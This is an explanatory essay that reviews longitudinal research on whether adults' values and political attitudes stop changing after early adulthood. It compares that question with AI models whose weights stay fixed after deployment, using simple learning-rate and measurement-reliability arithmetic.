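# Do human values stop changing after early adulthood? Longitudinal evidence and the comparison with trained AI models

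## What would it mean for a person's values to freeze, and how could anyone tell?

Values are the broad aims that a person treats as important across situations, such as the welfare of others, security or freedom. People acquire values in childhood and revise them in adolescence. Psychologists and political scientists have long asked how much adults still revise them, and have studied this by questioning the same people repeatedly, in some cases over several decades.

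The question also matters for comparing people with AI models. After a developer releases a model, the numbers that determine its behaviour normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again. A human brain keeps learning from pleasure, pain and other people's approval throughout life. Some writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) conclude that continuing reward maintains or reshapes a person's concern for others, but does not do the same for a released model's concern, if it has any. This contrast would be much weaker if people's values also stopped changing at twenty-five or thirty.

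*Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, contrasts two accounts of how people change. (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward.) In the first, people keep drifting towards whatever ways of thinking and acting their inborn rewards favour in their present surroundings, so an adult among adults unlearns much of what suited a child among parents. In the second, the child learns a pattern and keeps it for life. Byrnes thinks the first is the better general account, with exceptions such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. Part of the argument is that the effects of parenting fade once children grow up. That may well be true, but it concerns the passage into adulthood and is little help in judging how much people change between thirty and seventy. Learning could also slow greatly without ever quite stopping,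 which would fall between the two accounts.

### The terms

Psychologists distinguish values from attitudes. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) gives mosquitoes and capitalism as examples of such things. A value is more abstract and applies across situations, so someone can value equality for fifty years while changing their mind about the minimum wage. People's attitudes can also be for or against something, whereas they regard most values as good and differ mainly in how they rank them.

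The most widely used list of values, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, sorts them into ten types arranged in a circle. Neighbouring types have similar motives, and opposite types tend to conflict. Concern for other people's welfare is opposite power and achievement, and a taste for novelty and independence is opposite security, conformity and tradition. This matters for whether values freeze because a change in one type seems to come with changes in others. In experiments that Hanel and colleagues review, raising the importance of one type also raised the importance of its neighbours and lowered that of its opposites.

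A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. The most common model has five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Noba's teaching text *Personality Traits* says that traits "imply consistency and stability", so a very extraverted person should be sociable in different settings and at different times. Psychologists also treat some persistence as part of what values are. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) describes values as a stable part of a person's psychological profile, slower to shift with circumstances than attitudes or needs. These definitions don't establish how long the stability lasts, but they do lead us to expect some, so finding it is weak evidence that a person's values have frozen.

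Caring about something here means being moved to act by it. This differs from knowing that it matters to others, since a person can know every detail of a neighbour's religious duties and feel no pull to perform them. Surveys mostly measure caring indirectly, by asking people how important something is to them, and people often act against the values they profess, as Beren Millidge points out in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the path from values through attitudes to behaviour by observing the behaviour instead of asking people about it. So when a panel of adults gives the same answers for twenty years, the safest conclusion is that their professed values held steady. Their caring probably did too, but the answers don't show that directly.

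Reward is an outcome signal, such as pleasure, pain or approval, that strengthens or weakens the tendencies that led to it. Writers disagree about how much of human motivation it explains. Byrnes argues in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the brain's innate reward function, which marks pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Millidge thinks values are mostly social constructions that people learn through language and are only loosely tied to innate drives.

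An AI model's neural network consists of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, called its weight, that controls how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the network behaves usefully. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the news site Transformer, equates learning with this updating, which stops when a company puts the model into use. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. If the chatbot seems to remember the user the next week, that is because the software around the model keeps notes in a separate store and feeds them back in.

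Frozen weights are a choice about how to run a model, and developers do change deployed models in steps. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it, as *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that the models inside AI agents get such updates infrequently, if at all. The company behind the coding tool Cursor is an exception. According to its *Real-time RL for Composer*, it adjusts all the weights of its model in response to users' reactions and produces a new version every five hours. Companies more commonly offer memory features and leave the weights alone, and automatic weight changes after release are still mostly a research topic, according to *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi,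 Paskov and colleagues).

Plasticity is the capacity of a brain or network to be changed by further learning, whether or not it is changing now. A deployed model has plenty of plasticity, since its weights would change as soon as the developer resumed training. An adult whose values have not changed since 1995 may have lost plasticity, or may still have it but have had no reason to change.

### A simple rule for learning from reward

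A little arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Let v be how much a person cares about something, say the welfare of strangers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let r be the level of caring that the person's current rewards support, meaning the level at which v would eventually settle if those rewards went on indefinitely. Let a be the yearly learning rate, the fraction of the gap between v and r that closes in a year. Then, each year:

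v(new) = v + a(r − v)

If v starts at 0.5 and a = 0, v stays at 0.5 whatever the rewards are. A deployed model is in this state between updates, and this is what "frozen" means in the strict sense.

Now let a = 0.1 while r stays at 0.5. The gap between r and v is zero, so v stays at 0.5 indefinitely. This person can still learn, but gives the same answers as the frozen person in every survey. Their answers would differ only after a disturbance. If a bad experience lowered v to 0.4, the steady rewards would pull it back towards 0.5 by a tenth of the remaining gap each year. The frozen person's v would stay at 0.4, supposing that anything could lower it at all. The pull back towards 0.5 is roughly what it would mean for reward to maintain a value.

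Finally, let r rise to 0.8. Perhaps the person has moved to a town where people warmly approve of kindness to strangers. With a = 0.1, v goes to 0.53 after one year, to about 0.56 after two and to about 0.70 after ten. With a = 0.01, it reaches only about 0.53 after ten years. In general the gap shrinks by a factor of (1 − a) every year, so after n years

v = r − (r − v₀)(1 − a)ⁿ

where v₀ is the starting value. The faster learner closes half the gap in under seven years. The slower one needs about sixty-nine, which is longer than most people's adult lives, and after forty years has got to about 0.60.

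So stable values in steady surroundings don't show that learning has stopped. Forty years of identical answers are consistent with a learning rate of zero, and equally consistent with a rate of 0.1 if the rewards never changed. Telling the two apart requires cases in which an adult's rewards change and stay changed. Even then, a very slow learner is hard to distinguish from someone who has stopped learning, because after a decade the two differ by only 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. A survey of thousands might detect a difference that small in the group average, but nobody could see it in an individual.

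The rule is an illustration, and nobody has established that the brain handles values this way. The term (r − v) resembles a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the brain expected. Millidge describes the chemical messenger dopamine as carrying signals of that kind to the brain regions that select actions. But how much someone cares about strangers is hardly a single number, and the learning rate may differ between values and fall with age. No instrument can measure r, the level of caring that a job or a marriage supports, so in practice researchers study events instead. The review by Leijen and colleagues includes studies of people before and after an earthquake, a terrorist attack, emigration, university and the birth of a child. Each of these events surely changes a person's rewards, but it also changes much else.

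### Change without reward

Adults can also change their values for reasons other than reward, such as argument. Hanel and colleagues describe experiments in which participants read an essay attacking the importance of equality. People who had first read and rated reasons for and against equality changed their ratings less than people who had not. Hanel and colleagues explain that people rarely question their values and so have few defences ready when someone else does. An attack on equality could even shift attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did. These effects are short-term, and a lower rating just after reading an essay doesn't show that someone will live differently. Still, the participants had gained a set of reasons while their circumstances stayed the same.

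Information can also change values. Learning how factory farms operate may alter what someone treats as important, even if nobody rewards or punishes them for it. Aging can change values too, since a person whose balance is failing has a new reason to prize security. Leijen and colleagues report that Schwartz lists physical decline as a source of value change in adults, alongside life events such as marriage or retirement and upheavals such as war, famine or economic crisis.

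The claim that reward shapes values rules out less as the definition of reward broadens. A defender of the reward account could reply that all of this works through reward, since a good argument is satisfying to think about, agreement wins approval, and a fall hurts. That may be true, but under a broad enough definition, no observation could count against the claim. If reward means only an outcome signal, the evidence is weak in both directions, because values can stay steady while learning continues and can change for reasons other than reward.

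### Four measures

"Did people's values change?" can mean several things, and researchers measure them separately.

Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another. Researchers measure how much each person values something, such as security, at two dates and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that people rank in the same order both times, while 0 means that the first scores don't help predict the second.

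Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average, and it is independent of rank order. If everyone's concern for strangers rose by 0.2, the average would rise by 0.2 but the rank-order correlation would still be 1. If half the group became kinder and the other half less kind by the same amount, the average would stay the same even though the ranking changed greatly. Researchers who report only one of the two figures can therefore miss a large change.

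Stability can also mean that a person keeps ranking their values in the same order, such as benevolence first, self-direction second and power last. Leijen and colleagues measured this by correlating each Dutch respondent's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61. This somewhat overstates individual stability because, as Hanel and colleagues report, people in most countries put benevolence at or near the top and power at the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings would tend to be similar.

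The scoring method can also miss some kinds of change. Leijen and colleagues scored each value's importance relative to the person's other values, which is standard practice because some people give high marks to everything. If someone came to care more about every value by the same amount, their scores would not change. The scores would also miss a change in what someone meant by equality if they kept rating it "very important". When researchers asked people in Brazil, India and Britain for typical examples of equality, some mentioned treating all children alike, and others mentioned equal pay or the abolition of racism.

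The remaining measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. People misread questions, answer in a bad mood, or hesitate between two boxes and pick one. With a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variation between people is noise of this sort. Random noise mostly cancels out of a group average, but it drags every correlation down. If the reliability is the same at both dates and the noise on one date has nothing to do with the noise on the other, then

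observed correlation = reliability × true stability over the interval

Suppose the values of two populations are measured with a reliability of 0.8. In the first population, nobody's values change. In the second, they shift a little, so that the true correlation is 0.98 from each year to the next and 0.98ⁿ over n years.

| Years between surveys | Observed correlation, values fixed | Observed correlation, true yearly stability of 0.98 |
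|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

These populations would be indistinguishable after one year but very different after forty. A single retest correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the interval and the reliability of the questionnaire. A correlation of 0.65 could come from people with frozen values and an unreliable questionnaire, or from people with slowly changing values and a reliable one. Comparing correlations over different intervals separates the two cases, because in a frozen population the correlation stays flat as the interval grows, however noisy the questions are.

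Researchers can separate true change from measurement error if they have correlations over two different intervals. Dividing the ten-year figure in the last column by the one-year figure removes the reliability and leaves nine years of true change, and the ninth root of the result is 0.98. In Dutch data, Leijen and colleagues found an average rank-order correlation across the nine values of 0.53 between 2008 and 2009 and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. Most of the drop below 1 had appeared after one year, and the next eleven years lowered the correlation by only another 0.09. If the rate of change was constant, the true yearly stability would be about 0.98 and the reliability a rather poor 0.54. The low one-year correlation would then mostly reflect measurement error, with these adults' values changing only slowly. This estimate pools people aged 16 to 84, whose values may have changed at different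 speeds. Studies with three or more dates also let researchers test whether a change lasts or fades back towards a fixed baseline.

### Age, generation and period

The cheapest way to study ageing is to survey people of all ages once and compare them. In such surveys, older people have repeatedly given more weight to security, conformity and tradition, and younger people more to novelty and independence. This pattern alone doesn't show that people grow more conservative as they age, because the older people also grew up in a different period.

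The surveys cannot support that conclusion. Suppose that in 2020 a group of 70-year-olds prize security more than a group of 25-year-olds do. They may have come to prize it as they grew older. Or they may have prized it since childhood because of the world they grew up in, and today's 25-year-olds may never come to resemble them. A single survey can't separate the effects of age and generation, because everyone of the same age was born at about the same time. The historical period can also affect the results. An epidemic or a recession in the survey year may have alarmed the old more than the young, which would look like an effect of age.

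Panel studies, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly over years, remove part of the difficulty. A person's year of birth never changes, so generation alone cannot explain a change in that person's answers. But age and period advance together in these studies. Someone who was 25 in 2007 and 30 in 2012 had aged five years and also lived through a financial crisis, and Hanel and colleagues cite evidence that the 2008 crisis made young Europeans care more about security and tradition. A researcher following only that age group could easily have attributed the effect of the crisis to getting older.

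More data of the same kind will not fully solve this, because the three quantities are locked together by definition:

age = year of survey − year of birth

Any account of how values depend on age, year of survey and year of birth can be changed without affecting its fit to the data. A second account could add k points for each year of age, subtract k points for each later year of survey, and add k points for each later year of birth. These changes add up to k × (age − year of survey + year of birth), which is always zero, so both accounts fit every observation equally well but imply different effects of ageing. To choose between them, a researcher has to assume something, for instance that historical events affect people of all ages equally.

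The same problem affects arguments from cultural change. Byrnes cites the collapse of American opposition to gay marriage as evidence that people do not get stuck in what they learned as children. But public opinion can shift without any individual changing their mind, if older generations die and younger people with other views take their place. Social scientists call this cohort replacement. If deaths and eighteenth birthdays replace about 2% of a country's adults each year, they replace about a fifth in ten years. Replacement could then shift opinion by at most about 20 percentage points in that time, and only if every newcomer disagreed with the person they replaced. Faster shifts require living people to have changed their views. Even these are changes in attitude, though, and someone may come to support gay marriage because of a value they already held, such as fairness.

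The most useful design follows several generations through the same years. Leijen and colleagues did this with 1,599 Dutch people, surveying them seven times between 2008 and 2020. They found most of the change among Millennials and none in the oldest generation. Historical events that affected everyone equally should have changed all four generations in the study by similar amounts, so the difference suggests that values settle with age. But the Millennials were also the youngest people in the study, and twelve years of data from one country cannot show whether they changed more because of their age or their generation. Distinguishing the two would require answers to the same questions from an earlier generation when it was young.

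## Are young adults more open to political change than older ones?

Unlike the Dutch study of values, political scientists have some records of how earlier generations answered the same questions when they were young. American panel studies have followed individual voters' party loyalties and policy opinions since the 1950s, and a few smaller studies began before the Second World War. These studies measure attitudes rather than values, but party loyalty often lasts for decades and influences many other opinions, so it is a reasonable place to look for signs that people's views become more stable with age.

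### Generations and the rival age curves

The idea that politics influences people most when they are young goes back at least to a 1928 essay by the sociologist Karl Mannheim. He thought that people's first impressions of public life come to seem like the natural state of the world, and that they interpret later events in that light. A war would then affect an eighteen-year-old differently from a fifty-year-old, and people who were young at the same time would continue to resemble one another. But he did not expect whole age groups to think alike. Students who marched in the same protests would have more in common than twenty-year-olds in general.

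In 1965 the demographer Norman Ryder made the idea easier to study by proposing that researchers compare cohorts, groups of people born in the same few years, as they age. Ryder thought young adults were especially open to change because they are old enough to join new movements but don't yet have a career, household or children that would make change harder. On that reasoning, a fifty-year-old who lost all three might become more open to change again.

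Neither Mannheim nor Ryder specified how fast openness falls or whether it ever returns. Visser and Krosnick (1998), in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, set out the answers that later researchers proposed:

| Hypothesis | Openness in early adulthood | In middle age | In old age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionable years | High, then a sharp drop | Low | Low |
| Increasing persistence | High | Lower | Lowest |
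| Life stages | High | Lowest | Higher again |
| Lifelong persistence | Low | Low | Low |
| Lifelong openness | At least moderate | At least moderate | At least moderate |

Increasing persistence would make sense if each year's experience added a little support for what people already think, and if their friends became more like them. The life-stages hypothesis adds that people may become more open again in old age, as they lose friends who shared their views, change roles when they retire, and perhaps find it harder to think of counterarguments. Under lifelong persistence, children absorb their basic loyalties before they can vote. Lifelong openness is more about how open people are than about how their openness changes with age, so it is compatible with some decline.

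Each hypothesis is roughly a claim about how the learning rate a changes with age in the rule v(new) = v + a(r − v), where v is a person's current view and r is the view their surroundings support. But panel surveys measure only how far people's views moved, which depends on both a and the gap between v and r. Leaving home, starting work and voting for the first time probably widen that gap for young adults, so they would change more than their parents even if everyone learned at the same rate.

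### The American election panels

Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested the impressionable-years hypothesis against the increasing-persistence hypothesis. They used panels from the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of American voters, covering 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980. Interviewers questioned each panel at least three times, so Krosnick and Alwin could use correlations over different intervals to separate real change from measurement error, as in the Dutch data.

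Three interviews give three correlations: between the first and second, the second and third, and the first and third. If the reliability of the answers stays the same, and each change becomes the starting point for the next, then

reliability = (first–second × second–third) ÷ first–third

true stability from first to second = first–third ÷ second–third

Young and old voters can show the same correlation between neighbouring interviews even if the young change their minds more. In an invented example, that correlation is 0.54 for both groups, but the correlation between the first and third interviews is 0.36 for the young and 0.49 for the old. The formulas then give the young a reliability of about 0.8 and a true stability of about 0.67, so they answer carefully but change their minds. The old have a reliability of about 0.6 and a true stability of about 0.9, so they answer erratically but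 hardly change their minds. Krosnick and Alwin estimated reliability and stability with structural equation models, which find the values that best reproduce the observed correlations.

They found that stability was lowest among people aged 18 to 25 and higher throughout the rest of adult life. It did not keep rising with each decade, so they rejected the increasing persistence hypothesis. People over 65 answered less consistently. In their models, this drop came from noisier answers rather than renewed openness, much as with the old voters in the example.

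Visser and Krosnick point out that these surveys did not cover student dormitories or military bases. If young people living there had firmer opinions than others their age, the panels would have exaggerated how changeable the young are. Rising education may have had the opposite effect, making recent generations of young adults look steadier than their age alone would make them. Better-educated people tend to change their political attitudes less, and the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who had completed a year of college rose from 18% in 1952 to 45% in 1993.

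### The women of Bennington College

A four-year panel can compare people of different ages, but it can't show whether someone who changed their view at twenty still held the new one at seventy. A study at Bennington College, then a small women's college in Vermont, came close to showing this.

The psychologist Theodore Newcomb taught at Bennington College and studied its students in the second half of the 1930s. Most came from prosperous, conservative families, while the teachers were largely liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 43% of second-year students and 15% of third- and fourth-year students. Newcomb also followed individual students through college and saw many become more liberal.

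Newcomers to the college who wanted to be liked had a reason to move left. The less conservative students were more likely to become leaders, and students tended to name liberal classmates as close friends. But newcomers also heard new arguments and learned more about the Depression, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from approval and how much from persuasion.

Newcomb and three colleagues followed up with the women in the early 1960s. Most were still liberal, and about 60% had preferred Kennedy to Nixon in 1960, far more than one would expect of women from such families. Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen joined Newcomb for another follow-up in the 1980s, when most of the women were in their late sixties or older. The women favoured Walter Mondale over Ronald Reagan by about three to one in 1984, while most educated women of their generation favoured Reagan.

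The views that these women formed at about twenty largely lasted for fifty years, helped by their surroundings. Those who stayed liberal had mostly married and befriended people with similar politics, while those who drifted back towards conservatism more often lived among conservatives. In the learning rule, a liberal husband and liberal friends keep r close to v, so v changes little at any learning rate.

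The women had chosen these husbands and friends, probably in part for their politics, so a woman's attitude could lead her to the people who later sustained it. The direction of influence is uncertain because some of the women who married conservatives may already have been wavering. A cleaner test would need liberal graduates to move to conservative towns for reasons unrelated to their politics, which Newcomb could not arrange.

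### Two longer panels

Bennington's students attended an unusual college in an unusual decade. Jennings and Stoker (1999) studied a much more ordinary group in *The Persistence of the Past*. Researchers surveyed a national sample of 1,669 American high-school seniors and their parents in 1965. They surveyed both generations again in 1973 and 1982, and the younger one again in 1997. By then the former students were about fifty, and 935 of them had taken part in every round.

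The correlations between successive interviews include these:

| Attitude | Students, 18–26 | Students, 26–35 | Students, 35–50 | Parents, 46–54 | Parents, 54–63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party identification | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Prayer in schools | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Civic tolerance | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| School integration | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
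| Trust in government | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Every attitude became more stable after age 26, including the two others measured in all four rounds. The figures for ages 35 to 50 are more impressive than they look, because they cover fifteen years, compared with only nine for the previous interval.

A rough calculation for party identification, adjusted for the different intervals and assuming a reliability of 0.9 throughout, suggests that true stability fell short of 1 by about 7% a year between ages 18 and 26, under 4% between 26 and 35, and about 2% between 35 and 50. For the parents, the figure was about 1% a year. This gradual settling is closer to increasing persistence than to a sudden drop in openness to change at twenty-five. The calculation could mislead if people's answers also became more reliable with age. Jennings and Stoker did not correct for measurement error,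 though they doubted that doing so would change the pattern much. The parents also belonged to another generation, which may have had firmer party loyalties from the start.

On other subjects, older people's views weren't always more stable. The correlation between the former students' views on legalising marijuana at 35 and at 50 was 0.60, while their parents' correlation was only 0.48 over a shorter interval, from 54 to 63. The gap was similar for the women's movement. Both issues were new when the students came of age, and Jennings and Stoker suggest that the young could build political identities around them, while their parents had to fit them into identities they already had. If so, stability depends partly on how long a person has held an attitude and not just on the person's age, so a sixty-year-old with firm views on trade unions may be quite unsettled about marijuana.

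Stability also varied with political activity. Jennings and Stoker split the students into a more and a less active half, based on how many acts such as campaigning, protesting and letter-writing they reported for 1965 to 1973. Between 18 and 26, the more active half were less stable in their party identification, with a correlation of 0.46 (compared with 0.55 for the less active half). Their correlation then rose to 0.66, slightly above the others' 0.64, and they became the more stable group on most issues. Most of their attitudes at 26 also predicted their party and ideology at 50 better, with correlations 50% to 100% higher than in the less active half.

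This fits Mannheim's expectation that a generation's formative events would shape only some of its members. It also suggests that age is a stand-in for political experience. If so, someone who first takes an interest in politics at 45 might have a late version of the impressionable years, but this study can't test that because it measured activity only in youth.

Sears and Funk (1999), in *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, followed 1,272 people for longer still, from about age thirty until about retirement. The respondents belonged to a study of highly intelligent Californians that the psychologist Lewis Terman had begun when they were children. They answered questions about party and ideology in 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1977.

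The correlations were about 0.80 between successive rounds and 0.65 over the full thirty-seven years. If all the change between rounds had lasted, the correlation over the three intervals would have been 0.80 cubed, or 0.51. The higher figure means that part of the apparent change was noise or shifts that people later reversed. Assuming the same amount of lasting change in each interval, the true stability was about 0.90 per interval and 0.73 for the whole period, so people did change, but slowly.

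Individual histories show a similar pattern. About 59% of participants kept the same party identification throughout, and another 6% changed it but later returned. On ideology, 42% never moved, and 12% moved but later returned. Most of the others shifted in one consistent direction, usually by a small amount, and few crossed from one side to the other. Stability also rose with age, even though participants were already about thirty at the start.

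Some of the changes may have come from long-held attitudes that had not changed. Respondents' 1940 views of Black Americans became less and less related to their partisanship up to 1960, a period when the parties paid little attention to race. By 1977, those views predicted partisanship somewhat better than they had in 1940. Sears and Funk suggest that the political agenda had changed, so people drew on opinions they had held for decades.

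Both panels probably make political attitudes look more stable than they generally are. The Terman group was unusually able, and the American party system was fairly steady for most of those years. Party identification is also among the most stable attitudes that long surveys measure (Henry and Sears, 2009), though even it changes.

### The years when events leave a mark

Another approach is to work backwards from how people vote to the events they lived through. Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021) did this in *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, using 215,693 survey responses from American presidential election years between 1960 and 2016.

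They treated a voter's leaning as a running tally of political impressions, and measured each year's impression by the president's approval rating. They subtracted 50 from the rating and reversed the sign if the president was a Democrat, so that positive numbers favour the Republicans. Eisenhower's 71% in 1960 became +21, and Kennedy's 88% in 1961 became −38. The lasting effect on someone's vote is then

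generational effect = group scale × sum over all ages so far of (weight of that age × that year's score)

The model estimates how much weight to give political events at each age. If events at 18 have a lasting effect, people who were 18 under a popular Republican president should still vote more Republican at 45 than people who were 18 under a popular Democrat. Testing this doesn't require interviews from when they were 18.

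The weights were close to zero in early childhood and highest between 14 and 24. At their peak, around 18, events counted nearly three times as much as later in life. After 24 the weights fell gradually, reaching zero at about 60. Ghitza and colleagues describe a generation's preferred party as nearly fixed by 40.

White Americans born in 1952 show that political leanings formed in youth can last but also weaken. They were between 9 and 14 during the popular early years of the Kennedy and Johnson presidencies, somewhat younger than the age when political events usually have the most influence. In 1972, only 53% of white voters under 25 supported Nixon, compared with 70% of older white voters. In later elections, white voters born in 1952 were consistently 5 to 10 percentage points more Democratic than those born in 1968, who grew up under Carter and Reagan. But the 1952 group never again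 leaned as Democratic as it had in 1968, and about twenty-five years of mostly pro-Republican events eroded much of its early leaning. Each event had less effect on people after youth, but enough events favoring the same party could still change a generation's politics.

Older voters also responded to the circumstances of each election. When a recession or an unpopular war swung the whole country, the model showed no clear difference between how far 18-year-olds and 70-year-olds swung. Among white voters outside the South, the young may have swung up to 40% more, while among white Southerners and minorities the best estimate was no difference. So older people seem to react to events about as much as the young do, but less of the reaction lasts as people age.

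Using approval ratings also avoids the problem that any two of age, year of survey and year of birth determine the third. The model derives the effect of each birth year from measured events instead of estimating each one separately. This requires assuming that approval ratings capture what shaped people, and that the same age weights apply to every generation. The model also describes only group averages, which can hide changes in individuals.

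The generational model fits some groups much better than others. Adding the generational effect to a model based only on election year, race and region raised the share of variation explained from 29% to 59% among white voters outside the South, but only from 32% to 43% among minorities. The effect was less than half as large for minorities. Ghitza and colleagues suggest that African Americans' steady support for the Democrats leaves little variation between generations, and that many Hispanic and Asian immigrants spent their formative years in other countries. The evidence for a formative window from 14 to 24 is therefore strongest for white Americans.

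Research elsewhere is mixed on whether early adulthood has a lasting effect on political views. In a 2002 study of Britain, James Tilley found stronger Conservative support among people who had come of age in the 1920s, 1950s and 1980s, when that party was dominant. In Algeria, Mark Tessler and two colleagues reported in 2004 that most generations had not been strongly affected by the circumstances of their youth. In the United States, Fisher (2025) finds a political divide between people born before 1973 and those born since, who began their adult lives voting considerably more Democratic. That is consistent with a lasting generational effect, but the youngest of these voters have been adults for only a few years and may yet change.

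### Openness and opportunity

Tyler and Schuller (1991) challenged the impressionable-years hypothesis most directly. They argued that older people might be as open as the young but have fewer experiences that give them a reason to change. They asked people of different ages about their attitudes and relevant experiences, and found that some of these experiences were more common among the young. The link between how good or bad the experiences were and people's later attitudes was strongest among older respondents, which Tyler and Schuller took as evidence that people stay open to change throughout life.

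Visser and Krosnick accept the distinction between openness and opportunity but doubt the evidence. Someone who expects officials to be rude may provoke rudeness, see it where others would not, or remember an ordinary meeting as a bad one. That person's attitudes would then shape the experiences they report, rather than result from them. If this happened more among older people, they would seem more open to change than they are.

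*Opening "Openness to Change"*, a study in *Political Research Quarterly*, compares how different age groups responded to the Watergate scandal, which led to President Nixon's resignation in 1974. Because the scandal reached everyone, the comparison holds exposure constant. Young adults gave the new information more weight, which supports the impressionable-years hypothesis. This is good evidence that opportunity is not the whole explanation. However, older people may have given Watergate less weight because they already knew a lot about Nixon and the parties, rather than because they had become worse at learning.

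In two telephone surveys, Visser and Krosnick challenged the political opinions of adults of all ages and found that in both, the youngest and oldest were the most willing to change their minds. In one survey, 1,511 Americans said whether their country should intervene in an imaginary war. Interviewers then asked whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46% said they would. In the other, 1,113 people in the San Francisco Bay Area heard an objection to each of their opinions on four policies about race, and 73% changed their position on at least one.

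Perhaps these people were only being polite to the interviewer. To avoid this problem, the researchers presented no argument in a third survey, of 505 people in Ohio. Half the respondents, chosen at random, rated global warming before answering questions about its possible consequences, and half rated it afterwards. Those who had already considered the consequences rated it more negatively, and the difference was again largest among the young and the old.

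The curves support the life-stages hypothesis and seem to contradict Krosnick and Alwin, who found no real loss of stability in old age. Both results can be true, because old people may be fairly easy to persuade but still keep their opinions for years if nobody tries to persuade them. The age effects were small, however, and people who change an answer during a telephone call may change it back by the next day.

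These surveys also questioned people only once, so the curve could reflect differences between generations rather than the effect of age. Later evidence makes that less likely. In *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course*, Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009) showed an argument against the death penalty to people who supported it or were neutral. The fitted curve was again lowest at about fifty, as in the Bay Area in 1986, although the fifty-year-olds now came from a later generation.

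### Why middle-aged people resist

Eaton and colleagues propose that middle-aged people resist persuasion partly because they hold more power. People expect a manager to be decisive and may think less of one who wavers. In a survey of more than 800,000 American adults, the share working as managers was highest in midlife. Middle-aged people were also the most likely to think it better to have definite opinions than to stay neutral.

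An experiment with 49 students tested whether power was the cause. Among students who did a vocabulary task containing words such as "boss" and "dominate", 62.5% then preferred definite opinions, compared with 24% of those who saw unrelated words. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and preferring definite opinions just after a vocabulary task is very different from refusing to change one's mind in a real argument.

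The death-penalty survey tested the explanation more directly. Among men with paid work, those who spent most of their time supervising others changed their minds less, and this accounted for part of the age curve. Women showed no age curve. Their power at work also peaked in midlife, but it did not predict how much the argument changed their views. Eaton and colleagues could not explain this difference between men and women. Power may be one reason why some middle-aged men resist persuasion, but it can hardly explain how ageing affects persuasion in general.

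If power explains even those men's resistance, they should become less resistant when they retire, which would mean they never lost the ability to change. Other proposed causes are also at least partly reversible. Visser and Krosnick found that middle-aged people consider public issues more important, feel more certain about them and believe they know more about them than younger or older people do. Sears and Levy, in *Childhood and Adult Political Development*, describe young adults as concerned with forming an independent identity and somewhat loosely tied to society, which is similar to Ryder's point about people without commitments.

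Political attitudes form mostly between the mid-teens and the mid-twenties, at least among the Americans whom these studies cover best, and party loyalties keep firming up into the thirties. The age pattern is much weaker evidence about the cause, since even someone who learned in the same way all their life could produce it. Suppose a woman begins to follow politics at fifteen and judges the parties by the simple average of every year she has seen. The latest year makes up a sixth of her opinion when she is twenty, but only one forty-sixth when she is sixty. Her views would barely seem to change by then, even though she was still learning in the same way, because each new year would be averaged with many earlier ones.

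## When adults change their survey answers, does the change last?

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother without a job. Suppose a man disagrees in 2006 and agrees in 2008. He may have changed his mind, or he may have long been unsure and happened to answer differently the second time. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with two interviews, but a third in 2010 helps, at least when they have answers from a large group of people.

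### Two models of a changed answer

The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote the two possibilities as models. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the one before:

answer now = previous answer + shock

The shock is anything that has changed the person's view since the last interview, such as news, an argument or a new friend. Its effect lasts because each answer starts from the previous one. Once we know the man's 2008 answer, his 2006 answer doesn't help us predict his 2010 answer.

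In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline:

answer now = baseline + shock

Here the shock fades before the next interview, and the person starts again from the baseline.

Both models allow answers to move a lot or a little. Someone who has never thought about foreign aid and guesses every time fits the settled dispositions model, even though their answers keep changing, while someone who changes their mind once in twenty years and keeps the new view fits the active updating model. Kiley (2021) studied 544 survey questions in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* and found that attitudes that are stable on average over the long term often fluctuate a good deal in the short term. Updating doesn't require good reasons, since a person who drifts towards their neighbours' opinions without noticing is also updating.

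The models differ in what they predict for the third interview. If the man gives a score of 3 in 2006 and 5 in 2008, the active updating model predicts 5 for 2010. Under the settled dispositions model, both scores are equally good readings of his baseline, so the best guess is their average, 4. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

expected third answer = c + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

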